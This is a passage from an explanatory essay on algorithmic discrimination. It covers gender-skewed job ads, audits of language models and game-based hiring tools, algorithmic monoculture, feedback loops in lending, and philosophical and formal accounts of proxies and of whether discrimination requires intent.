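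Global Witness, a non-profit organisation, later found similar patterns when it ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). Facebook's owner, Meta, said that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. But in a case it lost before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025, it acknowledged that its own algorithm can use gender.

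### Associations learned from text

Employers increasingly ask language models to compare job applicants. Developers first train a model to predict the next words in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. They then *post-train* it with examples of good answers and other feedback, so that it follows instructions. Neither stage has to include data on how well people do a job, so an employer who asks the model to choose between two applicants relies on whatever associations it acquired during training, including associations with names and dates.

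Researchers test for this much as economists test human employers, by changing the name on an application and keeping everything else the same. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different companies, each in its base and post-trained versions. They used career data to generate realistic vacancies and pairs of applicants for 76 occupations. In each pair, they varied one applicant's name to signal a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45, then recorded how often the model chose that applicant for an interview.

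The models tended to prefer Black applicants to white ones and women to men. Studies of human employers have found the opposite for race. In the largest such US study, which sent applications to more than 100 big companies, employers were 2.1 per cent less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, though the gap varied widely between companies.

Older applicants did worse in all ten post-trained models, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training had shifted choices against them in eight of the ten, and the average shift was 3.6 points. IBM's Granite 4 went from no measurable age gap to one of 10 points. Post-training had no such consistent effect on racial gaps. It almost eliminated a roughly 7-point disadvantage for Black applicants in two models, and the average change across the other eight was close to zero.

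Other audits have found bias in opposite directions. Bone and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Armstrong and colleagues that found discrimination against women, and another by Wang and colleagues that found the reverse. One theory is that post-training intended to make models fairer overcorrects in some cases. Itzhak and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the original training text is the main source of bias and post-training a secondary one. An employer cannot infer how a model will treat a group from tests of another model or another protected characteristic.

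The age result shows how a disparity can accompany an improvement. Applicants' qualifications explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 per cent in the post-trained models'. Race, sex and age together explained less than 2 per cent in both. Bone and colleagues could examine intermediate versions of one model family, Olmo. The post-training stage that trained the model on examples of good answers brought both the largest gain in judging qualifications and the increase in age bias. The researchers do not know which examples were responsible.

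The developers optimized the models first for plausible text and then for useful answers, and the disparity came from the training examples used at both stages. These findings come from tests of open models small enough to run on a single processor, using short profiles instead of full résumés. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

### When many employers use the same system

An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both employers use the same software. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms an *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a crop in which every plant is vulnerable to the same disease.

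Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6 per cent of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the post-trained models excluded older applicants more often, at an average rate of 20.1 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

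*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million actual job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants were screened by pymetrics, a vendor that uses online games instead of language models to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The objective was to find applicants who played like those employees.

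Across all applications, no group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the most successful group's, the threshold for scrutiny under US guidelines. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But among the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent had a statistically significant disparity that crossed the threshold. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding shares of positions were 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants and 0.8 per cent for Hispanic applicants.

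These disparities appeared even though the games contained no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The study does not show how they arose. Some employers' existing staff may have played the games in ways more common in one racial group, but Bommasani and colleagues could not examine how pymetrics had developed its models. They also had no independent measure of whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, and most applicants had not reported their race.

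Rejections also clustered on the same people. The models recommended rejecting 4 per cent of those who applied to ten positions from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In contrast, when Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the large study of human employers' callbacks, they found that about as many people were rejected by every employer as would be expected by chance. The two datasets cover different jobs and stages of hiring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

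The researchers then simulated what would happen if applicants applied more widely. Even the least successful of the 939 people in their sample got recommendations from 52 of the 495 models. But applicants who chose jobs in a realistic way needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Since the vendor stored an applicant's game results for 330 days, one poor performance could affect many applications.

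An audit of a single employer cannot detect this pattern, because each company sees only its own rejections and may have a defensible reason for them. The pattern also doesn't necessarily involve a protected characteristic. Someone could fail everywhere because of an unusual style of play that has nothing to do with race, sex or age.

### Decisions that become data

A system's decisions can also affect the records its successor learns from, which is called *feedback*. If an employer hires mostly people recommended by a pymetrics model, those people may later be among the "current employees" used to define success for the next model. Advertising platforms similarly use past responses to decide who sees future ads, and someone who never saw an ad could not have responded to it.

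One kind of feedback leaves gaps in the data. The lender in the earlier example needs a repayment rate of 85 per cent to break even, and refuses everyone in South because the rate there in its records is 82 per cent. Suppose a new employer opens there and the true rate rises to 90 per cent. Lending in South would now be profitable, but the lender has no recent loans there from which to learn this. The estimate stays at 82 per cent however often the lender retrains the model on its own loans.

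Another kind changes the people the system assesses. Swisher gives the example of a court that detains a defendant because software has labelled him "high-risk". Detention may disrupt his family and cause him to lose his job, which makes a later offence more likely. A borrower whom a lender labels "subprime" pays more interest, which makes default more likely.

A small calculation shows when such a process continues. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers in both districts would default at the ordinary interest rate, but South's old records show 14 per cent because of a factory closure whose effects have since passed. The lender charges people in South extra interest in proportion to this four-point gap, and retrains its model each year on the latest loans. What happens next depends on how many defaults the extra interest causes:

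| Extra defaults caused in year 1 | South's default rate in the old records | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 14% | 12% | 11% | 10.5% |
| 4 points | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 6 points | 14% | 16% | 19% | 23.5% |

If the lender causes k points of extra default for each point of predicted difference, this feedback makes next year's gap k times this year's. The gap shrinks when k is below 1, persists when k equals 1 and grows when k is above 1. The value of k has to be measured, and it will differ between loans, courts and job ads.

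In the middle row, the lender is still maximizing predictive accuracy. The model predicts that 14 per cent of borrowers in South will default, and 14 per cent do. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, because the lender's interest rate made the prediction come true. To discover this, the lender would have to offer some people in South the ordinary rate and see how many repaid.

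## What makes a feature a proxy

The lender described earlier refuses everyone in South, where most of group B lives. People who accept all the figures in the example may still disagree about whether district is a proxy for group, because they mean different things by "proxy". This is a practical problem for a programmer who wants to remove every racial proxy from a dataset, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition "far from obvious".

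Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a draft for a New York University colloquium, sorts existing definitions of a proxy into three families. Statistical definitions are based on correlations, historical ones on past discrimination, and intentional ones on the purposes of whoever chose the feature. Her examples include a life insurer that may not use genetic information but uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Another is a bank that may not use race but predicts repayment from postcodes, and so refuses a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. A third is a real Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men.

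### Correlation with the trait

Under the loosest statistical definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic. This covers almost every feature, since most facts about people correlate at least weakly with race. The size of a correlation also depends on which population an auditor measures. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) imagines a feature whose correlation with a trait is absent worldwide but strong in the United States, and absent in Georgia but strong in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring tool worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation matters.

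Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition, a neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the organisation comes "at least in part" from that harm. This can be intentional, or it can happen unintentionally when the protected trait is directly predictive. To test for the unintentional kind, an analyst adds the trait to the model and checks whether the feature still helps to predict the target.

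By this test, membership of the support group is a proxy for genetic risk, because it wouldn't improve predictions of claims once the insurer had applicants' genetic information. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the case, the group campaigns for African Americans to get better access to a genetic test for cancer risk. Charging its members more would probably harm Black applicants in particular, but this doesn't make membership a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race, if variables such as income and access to health care explained racial differences in life expectancy.

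Hellman argues that postcodes would still predict repayment after the bank added race to its model, because they also correlate with income and wealth. She concludes that the definition misses a plausible example of a proxy. But her summary of the definition requires a feature to predict the target *only* because it correlates with the trait, which is stricter than the definition's "at least in part".

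The lender example shows why this wording matters. In a mixed version, members of A repay at 89.5 per cent in North and 86 per cent in South, and members of B at 84.5 and 81 per cent. The overall rates are still 89 and 82 per cent, so the lender makes the same decisions as before.

| Version | Gap between districts, everyone | Gap between districts, within each group | Proxy if "only"? | Proxy if "at least in part"? |
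|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 7 points | 0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | 7 points | 3.5 points | No | Yes |
| District | 7 points | 7 points | No | No |

In the mixed version, half of the gap between districts comes from the correlation with group. Under the looser wording, district would be a proxy even if that share were one hundredth, so reporting the share may be more informative than a yes or no. Tschantz describes studies that do something similar by comparing the weight a model gives a feature when the trait is included and when it is left out. This comparison can mislead when the feature and the trait predict the target equally well, because some common training methods then split the weight evenly between them, and an auditor could conclude that either one is a proxy for the other.

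Prince and Schwarcz's definition concerns usefulness, so it can apply to the Massachusetts law even though the law was not meant to predict anything. If the preference was meant only to reward military service, being a veteran was not a proxy for sex, because the preference would have served that purpose equally well if half of all veterans had been women. Being a veteran was a proxy if legislators valued the preference for keeping women out.

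### Past discrimination

On historical accounts, whether a feature is a proxy depends on how it came to pick out the people it does. In earlier work, Hellman proposed and then criticized defining a proxy as a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic because of past discrimination or injustice. In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a version that does not require a correlation. On her account, as Hellman quotes it, a feature is a proxy if using it picks out certain people because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group.

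Johnson's subtitle is "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional". "Intentional" usually means "deliberate", but philosophers also call a thought or sign intentional if it is about something. She claims that a feature can be about a protected group even if nobody meant it to be.

Suppose that banks once refused loans in South because members of B lived there, and the houses decayed. Many members of B later moved away, so the districts now have the same mix of groups, but South's houses are worth little and its residents default more often. District could still be a proxy on Johnson's account, because the old refusals explain why a model singles out people in South. It could not be one on Hellman's earlier definition, which requires a correlation between district and group. Johnson's account captures a lasting effect of discrimination, but the model's refusals fall equally on both groups,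 and it is fair to doubt that they discriminate against B.

On both historical accounts, postcodes are plausibly a proxy for race, given the history of housing discrimination. The preference for veterans also seems to count as a proxy for sex, because most military positions were closed to women. But neither account covers the support group, because people with a genetic disease would probably want to meet others who have it even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

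The lender example leaves open why so many members of B live in South. If landlords in North used to turn them away, past discrimination explains why loan refusals fall mostly on B in both versions. If they came to South to work for its large employer, past discrimination may not explain this in either version. Hellman sometimes describes Johnson's account differently, as depending on whether past discrimination explains why the feature predicts the target. An auditor would then have to find out why members of B have less family money (in the group version) or why the employer is cutting jobs (in the district version). Either reading requires historical research as well as loan records.

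### The purpose of the choice

On the intentional account, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people by the trait. This is the view in US constitutional law, and in the 1979 *Feeney* case the Supreme Court did not treat the Massachusetts preference as sex discrimination. On this account, the insurer and the bank would have no proxies, because a training process found their features and nobody chose them to select people by genes or race. Hellman points out that machine learning would have almost no proxies, except where someone deliberately directed a system to use a neutral feature to exclude a group.

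The account does fit redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve areas where most residents were Black. Prince and Schwarcz treat redlining as the standard example of proxy discrimination by people, because the firms used location to hide a racial aim.

American law is less clear about whether such a purpose is enough to make a feature a proxy. In 2023 the Supreme Court stopped universities from favouring applicants because of their race. A university might instead favour applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. In a July 2025 memorandum, US Attorney General Pam Bondi called neutral criteria unlawful if they function as proxies and an organisation uses them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. Some legal scholars, including Hellman, defend policies like the university's.

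### Treating a feature as if it were the trait

The three accounts disagree about every one of the cases:

| Account | Support group | Postcode in lending | Preference for veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical ("only" wording) | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy, if the aim was to reward service |
| Historical | Not a proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

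Hellman accepts all three as descriptions of how people use the word "proxy", and she sees no way to show that only one is correct. She suspects that readers who consider a case like the support group are really asking whether the law should treat a decision based on membership as if it were based on genes. She thinks this normative question is the one that matters. If the answer is yes, the organisation has to meet the higher standard of justification that applies to the trait itself. It might still meet that standard, so calling a feature a proxy in this sense doesn't imply that using it is wrong.

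She argues that what counts as a proxy depends on the setting. If a club member, Sarah, signs a form that lets Paul vote on her behalf, he is her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes on Sarah's behalf, that person is her proxy under the rules, but should not count as one if the point of a vote is to let her make her own choice. A theory of proxies for discrimination similarly needs an account of what discrimination is and of why the law protects some traits and not others.

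Both are disputed. If discriminating means taking a trait as one's reason for treating someone worse, only deliberately chosen features can be proxies in the normative sense. If the trait only has to cause the worse treatment, all three accounts remain possible. Hellman prefers the causal view. She also thinks the law protects race and sex because distinguishing people by these traits is more likely to demean them than distinguishing them by, say, the first letter of their surnames.

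She shows what would follow from these views, though she doesn't defend them in the draft. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because excluding those graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. A preference for first-generation students is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity, because it is much less likely to demean anyone. Postcodes in lending are a closer case, but they are plausibly a proxy, because people associate refusing loans by area with the history of racial exclusion.

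This standard works best for features with a recognizable social meaning, which many features in machine learning lack. When the lender in the earlier example could no longer use district, it based its decisions on applicants' mobile networks and still refused most of group B. Refusing a phone company's customers expresses nothing obvious about B, so the network would probably not be a proxy on Hellman's view. Prince and Schwarcz would more likely count it as one, because they think laws against using directly predictive traits exist to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, however those outcomes come about.

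A court that asks the normative question can also avoid deciding where a trait ends. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, wheelchair use could be a proxy for disability or a part of it. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that some of the features a model associates with being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Hellman notes that whether a feature is a proxy for a trait or part of it makes no practical difference if the law treats the feature like the trait in both cases.

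Hellman also criticizes Johnson's method. Johnson wants to describe when a feature is "meaningfully about" a protected group, without deciding how the law should treat it. But Johnson tests her theory on examples, and assumes that if one of them "feels morally dubious", the feature must have a significant connection to the group. Hellman objects that these moral reactions may instead concern when a feature should count as the protected trait, which would make Johnson's theory normative.

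Johnson could answer that she offers the assumption only as a fallible guide, useful because intuitions are strongest in such cases. A moral reaction can help identify a proxy without being part of what makes it one, much as a smell can reveal a gas leak. But a meter can confirm a gas leak, and Johnson would need a similarly independent way to check her examples. Hellman sees no criteria that could provide it.

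### Definitions that software can check

Computer scientists have looked for definitions that a program can apply to a model. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require some step in the model's calculation to be strongly associated with the protected characteristic and to influence the decision. Write W for the result of that step and Z for the protected characteristic. W is a *perfect proxy* for Z if there are functions f and g such that

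P(Z = f(W)) = P(W = g(Z)) = 1

Under a two-way definition, a feature is a proxy for a protected trait only if each can be worked out from the other. If only the last digit of a zip code tracks race, that digit can be a proxy but the whole code is not, because race doesn't reveal the other digits. Without the two-way condition, the full set of inputs to many models could count as a proxy because of redundant encoding, where other data also reveal the trait.

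Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues measure the strength of the association:

d(W, Z) = 1 − [H(W | Z) + H(Z | W)] / H(W, Z)

H stands for *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. H(W | Z) is the uncertainty about W that remains for someone who has Z, and H(W, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if W and Z are independent and 1 if W is a perfect proxy. To measure influence, they replace one person's W with the value W′ of another person drawn at random, and see how often the decision changes:

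ι = P(p₂(X, W) ≠ p₂(X, W′))

Here p₂ is the rest of the program, which turns the features X and the result W into a decision. The model has *proxy use* if some step has an association of at least ε and an influence greater than δ, where ε and δ are thresholds that someone has to choose.

For the lender, W is the applicant's district. Its association with group is about 0.25, and replacing it with a random person's district changes the decision half the time. These figures are the same in every version of the example because neither measure depends on who repays.

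The definition is better at detecting a disguised proxy. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that approves applicants who are keen to get a loan if they live in white areas and refuses them if they live in Black areas. It does the opposite for applicants with little interest in a loan, expecting that few would accept one. If half the applicants in each area are keen, the approval rates are equal and an audit of outcomes finds no disparity. But an analyst who can read the program will find a step that sorts zip codes by race and affects every decision.

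Datta and colleagues do not treat all proxy use as discrimination. They rely on people, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle", to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, perhaps because of business necessity. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar tests of "proxy capacity" and "proxy use" for identifying direct discrimination under EU law.

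Tschantz compares several ways of defining use. One, from Kilbertus and colleagues, considers what would happen if an experimenter could set a feature directly. On this definition, a model uses W if there are values w and w′ for which

P(Ŷ = ŷ | do(W = w)) ≠ P(Ŷ = ŷ | do(W = w′))

Here, "do" means that the experimenter gives people the value w, instead of selecting people who already have it, and lets their other features change in response. Suppose the lender's model uses only mobile networks, and people who move to North usually switch to the northern network. Changing the district in an applicant's file but not the network would not change the decision. But moving the applicant to North would often change the network and therefore the decision, so by this definition the model uses district.

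*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* illustrates the approach with names as a proxy for gender. It reserves the word "proxy" for a feature that "should not affect the prediction", so someone has to make a normative judgement before applying the formula.

A feature can be associated with a protected trait and influence a model's output, yet hardly seem to be a proxy for that trait. In Tschantz's example, a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a test for the gene variant that causes it. The variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that the model uses the test as a proxy for race. A gym might also use members' locker rooms to predict which exit they will prefer. If the gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, this feature reveals sex perfectly, but the model relies on it because of where the rooms are.

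These examples suggest that it matters why a model uses a feature. Tschantz proposes an experiment in which an auditor trains models on datasets where the feature and the trait are associated and on datasets where they are not. In the lender example, the auditor could reweight the records so that both districts had the same mix of groups. Using district would then not help the model in the group version, but the model would still use it in the district version. The experiment therefore distinguishes the two versions, as Prince and Schwarcz's test does, but it also needs group labels.

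There is no standard way to remove an association from data, and different methods may give different results. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns, with no clear set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they are stronger.

### A limit on shared information

Swisher proposes a simpler legal test, which considers only a system's output. A system would be presumptively discriminatory if the mutual information between its decisions and a protected characteristic exceeded a fixed limit:

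I(Ŷ; Z) = Σ p(ŷ, z) log₂ [p(ŷ, z) / (p(ŷ) p(z))]

The sum covers every combination of decision and group. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits. A value of 0 would mean that the recommendations carried no information about race, and 1 would mean that they revealed it completely. Swisher suggests a limit such as 0.1 bits, or 10 per cent of the entropy of the protected characteristic. A claimant would not need to identify which of a hundred features caused the disparity. The organisation could still defend the system by showing that it served a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design would do so.

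The lender's decisions share 0.397 bits with group membership, or 40 per cent of its entropy. This is equally far over the limit in the group version, where district matters only because it predicts group, and in the district version, where knowing someone's group adds nothing. The test cannot distinguish the two versions because it uses only decisions and group membership, which are the same in both. Swisher might not mind, since one aim of the test is to avoid disputes about whether a feature is "really" a proxy. But the test is also meant to detect when a neutral classification substitutes for a protected one, and a high score shows only that the two are strongly associated. The test can also miss a real substitution, since the bank that disguised its redlining would score zero.

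The suggested limit is also permissive. A bank that approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants falls below the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines, since 45 is three-quarters of 60. If the two groups are the same size, its decisions share only 0.016 bits of information with race. To reach 0.1 bits, the approval rates would have to be about as far apart as 68 and 32 per cent. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, even decisions that completely reveal membership share only 0.08 bits with it. Dividing by the entropy of the characteristic, as Swisher suggests, helps with small groups, and lawmakers could choose a lower limit.

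Swisher expects that analysts could usually calculate the measure from the data used to train and validate a system. For many American loans, however, they would first have to estimate the applicants' race.

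## Whether discrimination requires an intention

The lender that refuses most of group B was only trying to maximize repayment, and nobody on its staff has thought about group membership. Some philosophers would conclude that no one has discriminated, however closely district tracks group. Their argument has three premises:

1. To discriminate against someone is to treat that person worse because of a trait.
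2. To treat someone worse because of a trait, one must have the trait in mind and count it as a reason.
3. An optimizing system has no mind and no reasons.

It follows that an optimizing system cannot discriminate. People can still discriminate through a system, just as an employer can through a printed form. But the first two premises also seem to imply that the lender's staff did not discriminate, because although they have minds, they never considered the trait.

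A sceptic who accepts all this can still want the law to restrain the lender. Benjamin Eidelson's book *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) defends a similar view of what discrimination is, but, as Sangiuliano explains, Eidelson supports laws against neutral rules with unequal effects because such laws open up opportunities for disadvantaged groups. Other philosophers think it useful to call these rules "discrimination" even if they are not, since the condemnation the word carries may encourage people to comply with the laws.

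### The case for requiring a mental state

It is hard to deny that an ordinary credit model lacks reasons, and Hellman describes such systems as "not motivated at all". The second premise needs more defence, because it assumes one of two readings of "because of". On the *motivational reading*, the trait has to guide someone's decision, while on the *causal reading* it only has to explain the outcome.

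On the motivational reading, discrimination doesn't require hatred. An employer who fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take maternity leave discriminates by sex, even if he only wants to stay fully staffed.

The best argument for the motivational reading is that the causal one is hard to limit. Eidelson objects that, under the causal reading, a state would discriminate merely by failing to increase funding for middle schools, since this would hold back disadvantaged pupils most. The causal reading also includes earlier causes. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of her religion, which she learned from her parents, the rejection would also be "because of" what her parents taught her.

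A common way to test causation is to consider what would have happened without the trait. Suppose a member of B lives in South and cannot get a loan. If she had belonged to A but still lived in South, the lender would have refused her too. But most members of A live in North, where everyone gets a loan, so if her address had changed along with her group, the lender would probably have approved her. The loan records cannot show which comparison is right.

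The philosopher Lily Hu raises the same problem about a boss who fires a woman for rejecting his advances. If she had been a man, he might never have made any. But if we imagine that she was a man and he was equally attracted to her, he would have fired her anyway. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about whether this kind of harassment is sex discrimination, which is what the test was supposed to decide.

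### Bias without a stereotype

Unconscious bias is a difficult case for the motivational reading. In Hellman's example, Jack hires Jane, who is white, over Jamal, who is Black. He sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race. If a person's reasons are only the considerations he thinks he is acting on, Jack has not discriminated by race. Eidelson can reply that an unconscious thought about Jamal's race may still be one of Jack's reasons. This reply allows the motivational reading to count Jack's choice as discrimination, but it assumes that Jack has such a thought, even if he is unaware of it.

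Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, argues that a bias may not be stored anywhere as a belief, in people or in machines. She imagines three academics who each assume that an elderly colleague, Jan, needs help to join a Zoom interview:

- One believes that elderly people are bad with computers, and says so.
- Another thinks elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else, and cannot explain why she offered to help. She may have an unconscious stereotype. But she may only be treating Jan like the most similar people she remembers.
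- The last has not considered Jan's age. He knows that she trusts Fox News, whose viewers tend to be older, and infers from this that she is bad with computers.

Johnson calls a bias *truly implicit* if it works like a stereotype without the person or program representing one. A simple program called a *k-nearest neighbours* classifier can have such a bias. Its records give people's ages and label each person good or bad with computers. To classify Jan, the program might find the five people closest to her in age and give her the label that most of them have. If Jan is elderly and most people near her age in the records are labelled "bad", she will be too. The program only compares distances between numbers, and its code contains no rule about the elderly.

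These examples show that someone can act on a trait without holding a stereotype about it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the person must have the trait in mind. The academic who cannot explain herself has noticed that Jan is elderly, so a sceptic can count Jan's age among her unconscious reasons. The lender's model is more like the academic who considers only Fox News, because neither has any information about the trait. Readers who think that academic discriminates by age should reject the second premise, but his case is less clear than Jack's.

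Some definitions avoid the difficulty by leaving out mental states. An entry in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics* (2017) requires only that the worse treatment be "in some respect caused by the properties that distinguish the groups". Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, starts from a similar definition and applies it to laws, policies and algorithms as well as people. Thomsen requires the trait to cause the treatment in a "suitable" way, but admits that the word is vague.

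Alternatively, we could say that a system acts because of a trait if it works as though it were using that trait. This definition would exclude the state that underfunds its schools. But the lender makes identical decisions in the group and district versions of the example. If only the group version counts as acting on group membership, applying the definition requires asking why the model relies on district, which raises the disputes about proxies again.

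In one of Johnson's real cases, the Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London had unfairly rejected women and applicants with non-European-sounding names. Its creator had written it after studying how the staff chose applicants. If the staff's choices were discriminatory, the sceptical conclusion implies that the discrimination stopped when a program began to reproduce them, which would be odd. A sceptic could answer that the program only passed on the staff's discrimination. But that answer doesn't apply to the lender's model, which learned from repayments and had no earlier discriminator to copy.

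### Systems that write out reasons

Hellman mentions that one could also resist the sceptical conclusion by arguing that some processes in a machine learning system are sufficiently like acting for a reason, but she leaves the question open. The question is more pressing for language models, because they can write out an explanation before making a choice.

Suppose a language model comparing two job applicants writes that one of them graduated in 1985 and may struggle to adapt, then recommends the other. The text counts the applicant's age against him, which is the content that the motivational reading requires. An auditor could test whether that sentence affected the recommendation by deleting it, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the choice changes.

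A sceptic can reply that a reason must be a reason from someone's own point of view, and that a sentence can affect what a model does even if the model has no point of view, just as a printed rule can affect what a clerk does. But a company rule against hiring anyone over 50 discriminates by age, and we can tell this from its content and how the company uses it, even though the rule has no point of view either. The sceptic would have to trace that discrimination back to whoever wrote the rule, which isn't possible for the model's sentence because nobody wrote it.

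Even if such a model has reasons, that would settle only a few cases. A language model can favour younger applicants without mentioning age, and the lender's credit model produces no text.

### Whether indirect discrimination is a wrong of its own

Another objection to the first premise is that there is more than one kind of discrimination. The law recognizes indirect discrimination, but the moral question is whether indirect discrimination wrongs the people it affects, or whether the law uses the word "discrimination" for some other purpose.

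The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that people who discriminate indirectly are negligent. They impose an unjustified disadvantage because they have not given other people's interests the same weight as their own. A driver who reverses without looking wrongs the pedestrian he hits, even if he has nothing against her, and on Moreau's view a careless lender wrongs applicants in a similar way.

Hellman has proposed a different explanation, that indirect discrimination *compounds injustice*. One of her examples is an insurer that charges a woman more because she has suffered domestic abuse, which predicts a shorter life. The insurer adds to the harm of the abuse and uses the abuse as its reason. In the lending example, a lender that refuses members of B as bad risks would compound an injustice if they have little family money because banks cheated their grandparents, but not if they have little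 for some innocent reason.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that the main problem is instead the overall distribution of advantages. Inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers who notice the pattern start using race to judge skills. People who expect to be turned away then have less reason to acquire those skills, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Where people mostly live and socialize within their own group, one person's bad luck also reduces the opportunities of others in the group.

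An accurate model prolongs existing disadvantage because disadvantaged people do have worse prospects on average. Eidelson points out that this would happen even if an employer could see the future and hired exactly the people who would perform best. Having to predict performance makes the problem worse, because successful people from a disadvantaged group tend to resemble other successful people less, so they seem less likely to succeed beforehand.

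On this view, a refused applicant has a legal claim because giving her a loan would help to break up the pattern, even if the lender has not wronged her personally. Indirect discrimination is then a distributive injustice, although Eidelson accepts that other forms of discrimination involve personal wrongs. His view also explains cases that Hellman's does not. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, the US Supreme Court recognized a sex discrimination claim against a minimum height for prison guards. Past injustice did not make women shorter than men, so the rule did not compound an injustice, but it helped to keep women out of those jobs.

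Eidelson's account seems less complete when a lender could easily have done better. Suppose a small change to the model would halve the disparity at no cost, and the lender doesn't bother to make it. The applicants it refuses have a complaint against this lender in particular, which would remain even if a government scheme later repaired much of the pattern by giving the same number of loans to other members of B. Moreau can explain this complaint better than Eidelson can. But if the lender looked for an alternative and found none that it could afford, it is harder to say that it wronged anyone, and Eidelson's description fits better.

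If Moreau is right, the lender can discriminate without intending to. Her argument does not show that the lender's software can discriminate, because negligence is a failing of people and organisations.

### What the main accounts imply for an unaware lender

Suppose the lender took reasonable care and hired an auditor, who mistakenly reported no disparity. Whether the lender acted wrongly depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

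**Disrespect.** In 1992 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that what makes discrimination wrong is a false belief that some people have less moral worth than others, and Richard Arneson later took a similar view. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects by imagining that animals and humans have equal moral status, and that two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals, one wrongly believing that animals matter less and the other knowing that they matter equally. The first scientist's false belief doesn't seem to make the experiments any more disrespectful.

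Eidelson therefore locates disrespect in how a person deliberates. Respecting people as equals involves trying to find out what their interests are and weighing them equally. Both scientists fail at this. The unaware lender does not fail in any obvious way, since it tried to find out how its model affected people and had no reason to doubt what it found.

Hellman argues that direct discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it does depends on social conventions and on the discriminator having power over them. In a country with a history of redlining, refusing loans by district could demean members of B, whatever the lender believed. Eidelson doubts that a conventional meaning matters by itself. A tourist who doesn't know the language might use a slur by accident. If no one is hurt and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to see what was wrong. A lender unaware of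 what its refusals mean is like the tourist, except that its refusals may still do harm.

**Harm.** On Lippert-Rasmussen's own account, discrimination is wrong because it harms people, especially those who are already undeservedly badly off. The harm is the same whatever the lender knew. But Eidelson notes that a refusal can spare someone harm, since borrowers who default may face foreclosure or bankruptcy. In the group version, 640 of the 800 members of B in South would repay their loans and 160 would default. If a default hurts a borrower more than four times as much as a repaid loan helps one, the refusals leave these 800 people better off overall.

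Harm accounts also cannot easily explain wrongs that do no harm. Sangiuliano imagines a man who fires a woman out of sexism. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his motive, and women in general are no worse off. Many people would still say that he wronged her.

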